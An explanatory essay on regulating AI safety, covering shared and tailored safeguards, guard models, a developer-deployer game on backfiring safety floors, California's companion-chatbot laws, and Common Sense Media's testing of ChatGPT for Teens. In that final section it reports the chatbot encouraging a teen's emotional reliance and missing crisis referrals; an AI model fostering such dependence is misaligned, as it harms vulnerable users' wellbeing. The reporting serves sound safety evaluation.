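Tailored safeguards can still work in a product that runs on an open-weight model. If the tutoring firm hosts the model on its own servers, pupils can't alter the model or switch off the firm's filters. These safeguards protect pupils from bad answers, but they don't stop a stranger from downloading the same model and running it without them, which creates the unguarded product in the example of 100 products.

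### Shared safeguards and written policies

Developers can deal with some of these limits by building shared protections into the underlying model. Suppose nine of the 12 hazards come from the model, and the 5,000 products run on ten models. Developers could run 360 tests a year for those nine hazards while deployers ran 60,000 for the other three, which would cut the total by about 75%. This assumes that deployers' prompts and further training don't undo the shared protections, and checking that would take some of the effort saved.

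Tailored safeguards are still useful when products also share protections. Suppose one shared safeguard covers all 100 products and stops a misuse 99% of the time, and each product adds its own safeguard, which independently stops 99% of what gets past the shared one.

| | Shared safeguard alone | With a tailored safeguard as well |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse succeeds for someone who tries one product | 1% | 0.01% |
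| Misuse succeeds for someone who tries all 100 | 1% | 0.63% |

The tailored layer makes success 100 times less likely in any one product. This protects the product's own users well, since most of them don't switch products, but it barely slows a determined attacker who is willing to try every product.

A shared safeguard also can't account for much context. A hospital nurse who asks about a lethal dose needs an answer, while a child at school who asks the same question may need help. If the developer sets one rule for both, that rule will probably be too strict for the hospital or too lenient for the school.

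Configurable guard models are meant to combine shared technology with local rules. An ordinary classifier learns its rules during training, so changing them usually requires retraining it. A configurable guard model instead reads a written policy each time it checks a message. The tutoring firm might write that the users are aged 11 to 16, that questions about laboratory safety are fine, and that the guard should flag anything that could lead a pupil to hurt herself. The product sends the guard this policy along with the pupil's question or the tutor's answer. The guard returns a verdict, and the product shows the answer, blocks it or alerts a teacher.

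OpenAI released a guard of this type, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 and published its weights. The firm could change the policy and have the new rule working within hours. It also wouldn't need to foresee every dangerous question, because the guard can apply a general description to cases that the policy doesn't mention. A policy about self-harm could cover questions about cleaning products or crash diets, as well as a message from a pupil who wonders whether anyone would miss her.

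But a small firm may write a bad policy. It might leave out eating disorders, or describe them so broadly that the guard blocks a lesson on nutrition. Teachers' organisations or child-safety charities could publish policies for schools to adapt, which would give small deployers some of the expertise they lack. Like other classifiers, guards also miss some harmful content and block some harmless content. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than its guard, which can also be slow and expensive to run.

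A guard model makes it easier to tailor safeguards to a product, but it still works only within that product. It wouldn't detect a fraud spread over three services, and nobody can make a person running an open-weight model use one.

### Whether AI is a product at all

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks governments should stop treating AI mainly as a product. In *AI Is Not A Product*, he accepts that comparing a new technology with an old one works when the two are similar, as with self-driving cars. But he argues that this approach fails for general-purpose AI, partly because product rules can't weigh its benefits against its harms.

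The general knowledge and skill at explaining things that can make a model a good tutor for children can also make it useful to criminals. Leicht thinks it is nearly impossible to remove one use without damaging the other. If lawmakers deal with each harm separately, anti-fraud campaigners will ask for rules against scams, biosecurity experts for rules about pathogens, and unions for rules about jobs. Few people will defend the benefits that these rules might block. Leicht expects either a mass of restrictions that stifles useful AI or a backlash that removes good rules along with bad ones.

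Lobbying can work this way, but this description understates what product rules can do. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects, and negligence law considers whether a precaution was worth the burden. California's DMV restricted Waymo on freeways without restricting its better-tested service. Leicht's objection is stronger when several authorities regulate the same model for different purposes. He criticises the EU's AI Act for subjecting some systems to general-purpose, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements at once.

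Leicht also argues that autonomous agents don't fit the usual division of responsibility, in which a company is responsible for faults in its tool and a customer for misusing it. An agent might act for many people at once, or follow instructions so vague that nobody clearly chose what it did. Developers can't predict in detail what agents will do, so they might not release them at all if they had to pay for all the harm agents cause.

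Unpredictability alone shouldn't have that effect, because insurers already cover unpredictable accidents, and a developer can limit an agent's tools without foreseeing each mistake. The worry is more persuasive when most of an agent's benefits go to people who never pay the developer. Under strict liability, the developer would then pay for the harm but earn nothing from most of the good, so a useful agent could be unprofitable.

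His third argument is that product rules miss harm that no single product causes. If smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, as some people believe, the damage came from many devices and apps together. A regulator who examined each one before release might have approved them all. Leicht adds that product rules also miss models that companies use only internally, a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

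He would have governments regulate the inputs to AI instead, meaning the companies that build models and who controls the data, computing power and models. His suggestions include transparency duties for developers, private oversight bodies and more work on keeping AI under control. He accepts that this approach would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that product rules might have prevented.

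The smartphone example doesn't support input rules very well. Rules about who made the phones, or how companies trained their recommendation software, might not have revealed the combined effect on teenagers any sooner. A school that bans phones in class regulates how pupils use them, rather than an input or a feature of one product. Input rules are more promising for internal models, because they can apply before there is a product to regulate.

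Wang and Barocas make a similar observation about generality but recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that the features all generative models share, such as their size and the computing power behind them, are easy to measure but predict harm poorly. Rules based on these features tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Wang and Barocas would instead regulate particular uses and their effects, and look for protections outside the AI system as well as in it. Arbel and colleagues want to regulate the technology itself, starting at the research stage, in addition to specific applications.

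Much of this disagreement is about how much a danger depends on where people use the model. Instructions for growing a deadly virus are dangerous in any product, so it makes sense to deal with them in the model itself. But whether a landlord's AI system rejects tenants unfairly depends on the applicants, the records and what the landlord does with the result. An inspector would need to look at the rejected applications, even with complete knowledge of the model's training.

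## Whether rules should bind the model developer, the deployer or both

A law against unfair tenant screening could bind the company that sells the screening software, the developer of the underlying model, or both. The choice affects how much each company spends on safety as well as who pays, because each sets its spending partly by guessing what the other will do.

In Fast Company Middle East, Benjamin Laufer, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, uses restaurants to illustrate the problem. If a law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but placed no duties on suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own checks because the restaurants would inspect the ingredients anyway. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari worked out when something similar could happen with AI. They extended the analysis in a paper of the same title, which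 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in July 2026. Their result is purely theoretical, with no data on real companies, and they warn readers not to treat it as a measurement of any existing law.

### The game between developer and deployer

The analysis takes the form of a game, which in economics means a set of players who each choose whatever pays them best. A regulator first announces the safety floors. The developer then builds a model and brings it to safety level b0. The deployer adapts the model and raises the level to b1, which is the safety of the finished product. Revenue grows with b1, and the two companies split it in a proportion they have already agreed. If s is the developer's share, the payoffs are:

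Developer: s × r × b1 − c0 × b0²

Deployer: (1 − s) × r × b1 − c1 × (b1 − b0)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety is for each company. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Each company pays only for its own improvements but gets a share of the revenue from both. If either would lose money, it withdraws, and both get nothing.

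The deployer moves last, so we solve for its choice first. Without a floor, it adds safety until the marginal cost equals the marginal revenue, which happens at b1 = b0 + (1 − s)r / 2c1. It adds the same amount whatever the developer did. The developer therefore knows that every unit of safety it adds will carry through to the finished product, and it stops at b0 = sr / 2c0.

If r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25, bringing final safety to 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

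### A floor that makes the product less safe

Suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach 0.38 and asks nothing of the developer. The product already reaches 0.50, but the rule lets the developer rely on the deployer to reach 0.38 alone. If the developer does nothing, the deployer would like to stop at 0.25 but has to continue to 0.38. The developer then receives half of 0.38, or 0.19, and spends nothing. That is slightly more than 0.1875, so it stops investing in safety, and the final level falls from 0.50 to 0.38. The deployer does more work than before, and its earnings fall to about 0.05.

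Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. In the example, any floor above 0.375 and below 0.50 backfires. With a lower floor, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so it carries on as before. A floor of 0.50 or more guarantees at least as much safety as the companies provided without it. When a floor backfires, the product ends up exactly at that floor, so the lowest floors in the range reduce safety the most.

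| Rule | Developer's level (b0) | Final safety (b1) | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Deployer must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the deployer alone raises safety. The developer does just enough of the safety work to keep the deployer from making a loss, because the deployer would otherwise drop out. A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this game. Here it raises safety to 0.75 at the developer's expense, and the deployer profits from improvements it didn't pay for.

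With floors on both companies, the product reaches 1.0 and each company earns a third more than it did without rules.

### Why a promise isn't enough

A binding rule can leave both companies better off, as with the two competing developers who both skipped their tests. Here, the reason is that each company receives only half of the revenue from its own improvements, and the other receives the rest, so each stops too early. Combined earnings are highest when the final level is 1.0 and the companies share the work equally.

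Suppose the companies simply agreed to do this. The developer keeps its word and brings the model to 0.5. The deployer would earn 0.25 by continuing to 1.0 as promised, but 0.3125 by stopping at 0.75. It stops at 0.75, which leaves the developer with only 0.125. The developer anticipates this, so it goes no further than 0.25, and the product ends up back at 0.5.

A law that binds both companies makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. OpenAI did so on June 2, 2026, when it published a proposal for a federal framework on the most capable AI systems. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that proposal provision by provision. A company might make such a proposal so that the promise is believable, but the game can't show that OpenAI had that motive. A company might also have a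 less respectable motive, because the developer in the table earns most when a strict floor binds only its customer. A developer's call for regulation is therefore more convincing if the rules would bind the developer too.

The companies might be able to write the promise into a contract. In the game, they can only agree to split the revenue in a fixed proportion, but Laufer and colleagues accept that other contracts might work better. If the deployer had to pay the developer a large penalty for stopping below a safety level of 1.0, it would keep its promise without a regulator. But a court would have to be able to measure safety, and the developer would have to be willing to police every customer. The case for a law is stronger when a developer has thousands of customers, or when a regulator can inspect things that the developer can't.

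### How general the results are

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form and any split that gives both companies a share, some floor on the deployer alone will lower safety. The proof uses a floor just below the safety level the companies reach without rules. If the product's safety falls to that floor, the developer loses hardly any revenue but can cut much of its spending.

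The harmful band is wider when the developer gets a larger share of the revenue. With the other constants still at 1, the band runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer's share is 20%, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if the share is 80%.

A companion theorem shows that, for any such split, a regulator can make the product safer and leave both companies better off by setting both floors slightly above what the companies would do anyway. The final safety level has to rise by twice as much as the developer's, so that each company does the same amount of extra work. In the example, floors of 0.30 for the developer and 0.60 for the deployer would give each company a payoff of 0.21.

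These theorems show that harmful and helpful floors exist, but not that either is common. Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, with different floors and revenue splits. Floors backfired in only a narrow range of cases, and the reduction in safety was modest. They benefited both companies in a wider range of cases.

### When safety isn't a single number

In the basic game, companies spend money only on safety. The 2026 version adds performance, such as how well a model summarises medical notes, and lets spending on one affect the cost of the other. Backfiring still occurs in every such game where, without rules, both companies would invest in both qualities. That includes cases where safety makes performance cheaper, doesn't affect its cost, or makes it moderately more expensive. If safety and performance conflict so severely that the companies would invest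 only in performance, a floor can't reduce safety because they wouldn't have invested in any.

The theorem about mutual benefit also holds, with one more restriction. When safety and performance strongly reinforce each other, slightly higher floors may not raise both companies' earnings, because the companies may already be investing enough for their own purposes. The 2025 simulations are less reassuring about rules that bind only deployers. In one set, the developer put all its money into performance and left safety to the deployer.

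Even this version assumes that the deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. The tutoring firm can add a filter to its chatbot, but it can't remove a model's knowledge of viruses. If a strict standard covered that knowledge, the firm would have to find a safer model or leave the market, and the developer would lose a customer by doing too little. But if the standard covered only what a deployer can test, the product could pass while the model still had that knowledge. Without the assumption, backfiring could therefore be either less likely or harder to notice.

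The game also assumes that a deployer never makes a model less safe. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that a company that modifies a model can make it riskier by improving its abilities or weakening its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. A safety floor that binds only the developer is less reassuring in that case, because the deployer might undo the developer's work.

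### When buyers don't pay for safety

The game fits fairly well when buyers will pay more for safety, as a hospital will for software that makes fewer mistakes in medical notes. It fits biological weapons badly, because most buyers would never notice whether a model could help someone make one. Without rules, companies might do little about that danger. A weak safety floor for deployers could then reduce safety only slightly, because there would be little to begin with. But companies would also have no commercial reason to want floors, because the extra safety would bring in no revenue. A government may still want to require it, to protect people other than the buyer and seller.

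### When some deployers cheat

Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that everyone complies. But suppose the deployer has a 50% chance of ignoring its floor without getting caught, and the developer can't tell in advance whether it will. The developer is then tempted to cut back only if a floor on the deployer alone is above about 0.44, so the harmful band is narrower. A floor can still backfire, though. With a floor of 0.45, the developer cuts its own level to 0.125, and the product reaches 0.45 if the deployer complies or 0.375 if it cheats, both of which are worse than 0.50.

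Cheating does more damage to the helpful rules. With floors of 0.5 and 1.0, it would reduce the developer's average earnings to 0.1875, the same as without regulation. A deployer that cheated would earn more than one that complied. A developer therefore has little reason to support rules for both companies unless it expects the regulator to enforce them on deployers.

### When one developer has many customers

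Developers usually sell the same model to many deployers, which gives them more reason to invest in safety. If two identical deployers used the model in the example, the developer would go to 0.50 without any rules, and both products would reach 0.75.

Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 0.63 for one of them, perhaps because it sells to hospitals. The developer then earns slightly more by dropping to 0.25. The hospital product falls to 0.63, and the other product, which the rule doesn't cover, falls further, to 0.50. So a rule for one sector could in principle make products in other sectors less safe. The effect depends on how much of the developer's revenue comes from the regulated sector, because a developer with many unregulated customers would lose more by cutting back.

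*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a different game, in which several deployers compete. Accidents cost the deployers money through fines or damaged reputations, and the developer can charge higher fees for a safer model. In this game, a weak safety floor for deployers changes nothing and a stronger one raises safety, so the floor doesn't backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to the simpler costs they used and to the competition and bargaining they didn't model directly.

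The timing of the bargaining probably matters. In Tsoy's analysis, the companies negotiate the fee after the developer has done its safety work. If the developer has done less, the deployer faces a larger bill and will pay less for the model, so the developer bears part of the cost it tried to avoid. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the split before that work, and the deployer bears the whole cost. Some of their simulations let the companies bargain over the split, but only before either had invested, and backfiring still occurred.

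Neither order is right for every product. A bank negotiating for access to an existing model is in a situation like Tsoy's case, while a hospital chain that agrees to share revenue from a model still in development is closer to the other case. Competition between developers could also reduce backfiring, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, because deployers could switch to a supplier that had done more of the safety work.

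The two analyses agree more about developers. In both, a minimum safety standard for the developer does not make the finished product less safe, and Tsoy finds that a moderate standard can increase the industry's total profits. A very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. But Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the agreement applies much better to everyday errors than to rare disasters.

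### Rules for models or rules for uses

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* calls regulating development a "bank shot", an indirect way of hitting the target. It argues that to prevent fraud, a government should prosecute fraudsters instead of making everyone who builds a useful tool assess how a fraudster might misuse it. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that federal law state that AI is no excuse for breaking criminal, civil rights or consumer protection law.

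The backfiring result applies only to laws that set a minimum safety standard for deployers and none for developers. It doesn't count against most of the laws discussed here. A law against fraud, for example, punishes the fraudster, and it gives the developer no assurance that a deployer will add the safeguards the developer left out.

Among laws that bind deployers, modest ones deserve the most suspicion, because a minimum set slightly below what careful deployers already achieve can backfire. A legislature might choose such a minimum to avoid controversy, since companies would have no obvious reason to object and the law would seem harmless. Some sectors may already have similar rules. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a professional user in a regulated sector, such as a bank, typically has compliance duties of its own. A developer that sells to banks can therefore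 expect them to check its model whether or not it has done so itself.

A small duty on the developer can prevent the problem. In the original example, with the deployer's floor at 0.38, a developer's floor of 0.06 would make cutting back unprofitable. The developer would voluntarily return to 0.25, and the product would return to 0.50. But if the deployer's floor were 0.49, the developer's would have to be about 0.24, almost as much as it does without rules. A regulator would therefore need a fair idea of what developers already do, information it often lacks.

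The same reasoning applies to liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them free of liability encourages that party to invest too little in preventing it. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step can be liable for a mistake caused by a faulty memory system, while the system's designer is not.

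Rules can bind both the developer and the deployer but give them different duties. Williams and colleagues would start with developers, which are fewer and usually better resourced, and require them to limit the risks from later modifications. Companies that modify models would have duties only where they could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A drawback is that a developer responsible for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones. The EU's AI Act already has separate requirements for developers and for companies that build applications. Many of the developers' duties concern testing, documentation and security, so they are only loosely comparable to a minimum safety standard.

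The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a third target for regulation, the large developer as a company, rather than its models or their uses. The United States already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change quickly. Such rules could cover how a developer manages safety work across all its models, which would make it harder to leave that work to customers. They wouldn't cover a small firm that turns a safe model into a dangerous product, and the Carnegie Endowment doesn't claim they should replace every other kind of rule.

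Evidence from real markets is thin. Laufer and colleagues offer two comparisons from outside AI. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for a user's post because it moderated content, while CompuServe, which didn't moderate, escaped liability. Congress then changed the law, partly out of concern that companies would stop moderating. The courts' rule is a good example of law that discourages care, but it penalised the careful company directly, which isn't what happens in the game. Amazon's deliveries are a closer match. Amazon sets demanding terms for the contractors that deliver its parcels, and has denied liability for fatal crashes, arguing that the contractor is responsible. But the example doesn't show that Amazon spent less on safety because a rule made its contractors spend more. Testing the prediction for AI would require comparing what developers spent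 on safety before and after a law that bound only their customers.

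## Laws that require safeguards inside the product

Once legislators have decided which company to bind, they must decide what to require of it. If they want chatbots to respond well when a child talks about suicide, for example, they could require every chatbot to show a button that calls a crisis line. They could require it to recognise at least 95% of the crisis messages in an official test. Or they could require the company to study how its chatbot might harm children and then reduce the risks it finds.

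Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, two American scholars of regulation, distinguished technology-based, performance-based and management-based regulation in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). In plainer terms, these are feature rules, result rules and management rules. One of Coglianese and Lazer's examples of a management rule is food safety regulation, which requires American seafood and meat processors to find the points where contamination could enter their production lines and write a plan for controlling each one.

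| Type of rule | What the regulator must know | How a company can comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Feature rule: show a crisis-line button | That the button helps in nearly every product the law covers | Put the button where few children will notice it |
| Result rule: recognise 95% of test messages | How to measure the result that matters | Train the chatbot on the test |
| Management rule: assess and reduce risks | What a good assessment looks like | File a thorough document and change very little |

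Coglianese and Lazer argue that feature rules suit industries where companies are much alike, and result rules suit harms that officials can measure easily. Management rules make most sense when neither condition holds. Chatbots vary widely and their harms are hard to measure, so this reasoning favours management rules for them. But officials who can't measure a harm will also struggle to tell whether a company's plan has reduced it.

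### California's first law and the veto

California began by requiring specific features in companion chatbots. SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines these as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. A company that offers one must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, publish the protocol's details, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

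An inspector could check the reminders in an afternoon, but a company can easily provide them without helping anyone, since a teenager can dismiss one and carry on. The word "knows" weakens the law further, because a company that never asks about age will seldom know that a user is 14 and so will seldom owe her the extra protections.

A second bill from 2025, AB 1064, was closer to a result rule. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Even a careful company would struggle to show that its chatbot was incapable of such behaviour, because every classifier misses some harmful exchanges. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it could keep children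 from using AI at all, but he promised to work on another one.

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, merged their competing ballot initiatives into one. Common Sense Media had earlier sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that the group co-sponsored, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Common Sense Media (2026) described the merged initiative as the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country. Other child-safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. The partners dropped the initiative, and legislators used its framework for SB 1119 and a twin bill, AB 2023.

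### The duties in Adam's Law

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, combines feature rules with management rules. The enacted text, which CalMatters publishes in its bill database, imposes these main duties on companies that let children use a companion chatbot:

| Subject | What the company must do | From |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Determine each user's age, or give everyone the protections for children | January 1, 2027 |
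| Crisis response | Refer a child at risk to a crisis service; for a credible and imminent threat, alert a linked parent or offer direct access to a crisis line | July 1, 2027 |
| Time | Limit a child by default to one hour per session and two hours a day | July 1, 2027 |
| Risk assessment | Assess and reduce risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot | July 1, 2027 |
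| Audit | Commission an independent audit, and another every two years | By January 1, 2029 for existing chatbots |

The definition of a companion chatbot is the same as in SB 243 and depends on what a system can do, not how the company markets it. Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots. It might also cover the maths tutor, if the tutor remembers pupils between lessons and can respond to a lonely pupil as a friend would. Colleges that offer a chatbot only for education are exempt, but the text has no similar exemption for firms that sell tutoring to schools.

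If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the enacted text lets the company either alert a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach 988, the US crisis line, or an equivalent service. This duty is weaker than early reports suggested, such as Lecher's, which said the company would have to alert parents. A company that chooses to alert a linked parent must do so as soon as practicable and tell the child, unless the alert would put the child at risk of serious harm, as it might if the parent is violent.

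Both options apply only once the company has determined that the threat is credible and imminent, so a company that is poor at detecting threats will have to act less often. A separate provision covers some of the missed cases. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

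The time limits leave much less to judgment. Only a parent with a linked account can change them. But the two-hour limit applies separately to each company, so a teenager can avoid both the limit and the break reminders by switching between different companies' chatbots.

The law also requires companies to turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default. They can leave memory on for users aged 16 and over if they have controls to stop it from weakening their safety measures. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support.

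### Risk assessments, audits and penalties

The management rules start with the risk assessment, which must summarise how the company evaluated four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. A company that used only public benchmarks must justify doing no other tests. Companies must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks they identified, so a company that looks less thoroughly has fewer risks to address. The company also decides, at least initially, whether an update changes the chatbot enough to need a new assessment.

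An auditor might catch a company that abused this discretion. The auditor gets access to the necessary documents and must report on the company's policies, internal controls and measures against harm, including documentation of how it tested them. But the text doesn't require the auditor to test the chatbot, so a company whose tests were mediocre could still pass if it documented them well.

The company must publish a high-level summary within 90 days of receiving the audit report and send a more detailed one to the attorney general, who can obtain the report itself only for cause. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. They still have to do the risk assessments and provide the features, but their work may get no independent check before then unless a prosecutor or an injured family challenges it.

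Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently failed to apply the time limits to 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million. Families can sue for actual harm, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. For these suits, financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

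The dates also seem to leave a gap. When Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, it deletes SB 243's specific duties towards minors, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. Unless legislators fix this, the break reminders will lapse for those six months. The duty to have a suicide protocol, which covers users of all ages, continues throughout.

### Who supported it and what changed

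SB 1119 became easier for companies to comply with as it moved through the legislature. The table compares the April version of its companion bill with the July and final versions of SB 1119.

| | AB 2023, April | SB 1119, July | SB 1119 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a parental alert | A substantial risk of any covered harm | A substantial risk of any covered harm | A credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm |
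| Deadline for the alert | 24 hours | 12 hours | As soon as practicable, with the crisis-line alternative |
| Audits | Every year | Every year | Every two years |
| Punitive damages for families | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |

An August draft would also have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Legislators removed this provision, which was the closest the bill came to requiring a specific result. Under the final text, companies must look for risks and respond reasonably, but they have no separate duty to make the product safe.

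Several groups that campaign on children and technology supported the bill, including Mothers Against Media Addiction and Transparency Coalition.AI. Others, such as Children Now and Encode, supported it but wanted it stronger. Opposition came mainly from business. According to the committee's July analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the duties overly prescriptive and burdensome, and TechNet, a technology trade group, said they overlapped with SB 243. The American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. The final law partly meets these objections by exempting smaller companies from audits for several years and deleting the overlapping parts of SB 243.

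OpenAI (2026) backed the bill in public and also wrote to the governor on August 28 to support it. Legislators amended the bill that day, three days before the Assembly passed it. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* reports that the changes included narrower grounds for families to sue. It also cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak to the governor the week before the vote. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly, and nobody has established whether OpenAI influenced the amendments.

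The enacted text only partly supports the natural suspicion that OpenAI helped write its existing product into law so that competitors had to match it. In its letter, OpenAI calls memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers, and teen accounts had it on by default in September, but the law will require it to be off by default for users under 16. The healthy-use features listed in the letter also include break reminders but no daily time limit. OpenAI therefore has some changes to make, although fewer than a company starting from nothing.

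### Whether such laws could backfire

Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for free expression and an open internet, warned about chatbot laws before SB 1119 existed. Its *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* discusses SB 243, AB 1064 and bills in New York and Congress. The group predicts that minors will lose access to useful tools, large companies will strengthen their position because they can afford lawsuits, and developers of open-source models will pay for harm caused by products they don't control.

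The prediction about access applies to SB 1119 too. A company that identifies and excludes children only has to check ages and publish a description of how the check works. Excluding them may be cheaper than building crisis protocols and parental controls, especially for a company that earns little from teenagers. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in November 2025, before any of these laws applied. Legislators may want a romantic role-playing app to exclude children, but it would be a loss if a good language-learning app did the same.

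Public Knowledge would rather see companies adjust their products for minors, and most of SB 1119 is about how to do that. The group's concern about open-source developers also applies less to this law, because it covers whoever makes a companion chatbot available to users. A developer that only publishes a model's weights is probably not covered. The AI LEAD Act, the federal bill that Public Knowledge criticised, put the heaviest duties on developers.

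Large companies could still gain, because a startup avoids the audits at first but must determine its users' ages, which could be expensive. This is fairly simple for apps, since app stores will give them an age range for each user. On the web, Eichen and Leong expect companies to need methods such as facial analysis or identity documents, because California's proposed regulations treat a user's own statement of age as insufficient. Adults would also have to prove that they aren't children, and would lose some privacy by doing so.

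### Common Sense Media tests ChatGPT for Teens

In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a former partner of OpenAI, published an assessment of the safeguards OpenAI had designed itself. Its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and half after. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asks OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it improves.

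For the crisis tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental-health prompts in advance and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named kind of professional. The testers posed as teenagers and recorded what ChatGPT offered. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals the psychiatrists thought necessary. The Youth AI Safety Institute's minimum for recognising clear disclosures of a crisis is 95%. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that the threshold is this high because a single miss can be fatal.

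In a separate test of parental alerts, the testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and played four teenagers in crisis: one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit disclosures, but none of the new accounts produced an alert. Two accounts that the testers had used for weeks produced two alerts each. Both alerts on the later account arrived within an hour. On the earlier account, which dated from before the launch, one took three hours and the other three days.

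The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager says. OpenAI replied that a link between two accounts takes several hours to become active, and that much of the testing had finished by then. The objection is serious because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks, so either explanation fits the basic pattern. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for longer than the roughly three hours required. Those accounts support its conclusion, but the institute doesn't report how many there were.

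Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account in the evening because she is worried about her son may get no warning that night. OpenAI added the waiting period to its help pages only after reviewing a draft of the assessment.

Some safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide or self-harm. Its answers were about half as long as before, which may help a teenager in distress. But it still tended to talk like a friend. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied in part, "You don't have to stop talking to me," according to NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026).

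The homework results were the clearest. With Study mode off, ChatGPT showed a reminder about studying in 91% of runs, but it completed the assignment in all 80 runs. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80% of runs. A teenager could also get out of the study hours set by a parent by deleting a single tag from the message. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was deliberate (*Not safe for kids*, 2026). The disagreement is about what the safeguard is for, so more testing wouldn't settle it.

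| What the testers found | OpenAI's reply | What SB 1119 will require |
|---|---|---|
| No parental alerts from new accounts | Many tests ended before the link was active | An alert or direct crisis-line access, once the company determines that the threat is credible and imminent |
| More than a quarter of warranted crisis referrals missing | Its own larger-scale data show more hotline resources displayed to under-18s | "Timely" support with a clear referral |
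| Accounts registered as adults never moved to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 | The system combines several signals and can take two weeks | A stronger age check, or the children's protections for everyone |
| Teenagers can leave the study hours a parent has set | The flexibility is intentional | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's reply about hotlines doesn't contradict the test, because the chatbot can show more resources and still miss a quarter of the conversations that need one. The company could answer the criticism better by publishing its own miss rate.

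The study has other weaknesses, most of which the institute discloses. It tested the two versions weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. It didn't measure how often its reviewers agreed. Its testers were playing roles, and a real teenager might hint at a crisis instead of stating it, which could make detection harder than in the test. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. That funding could encourage leniency, but the study's findings are critical, and an advocacy group also has an interest in alarming findings.

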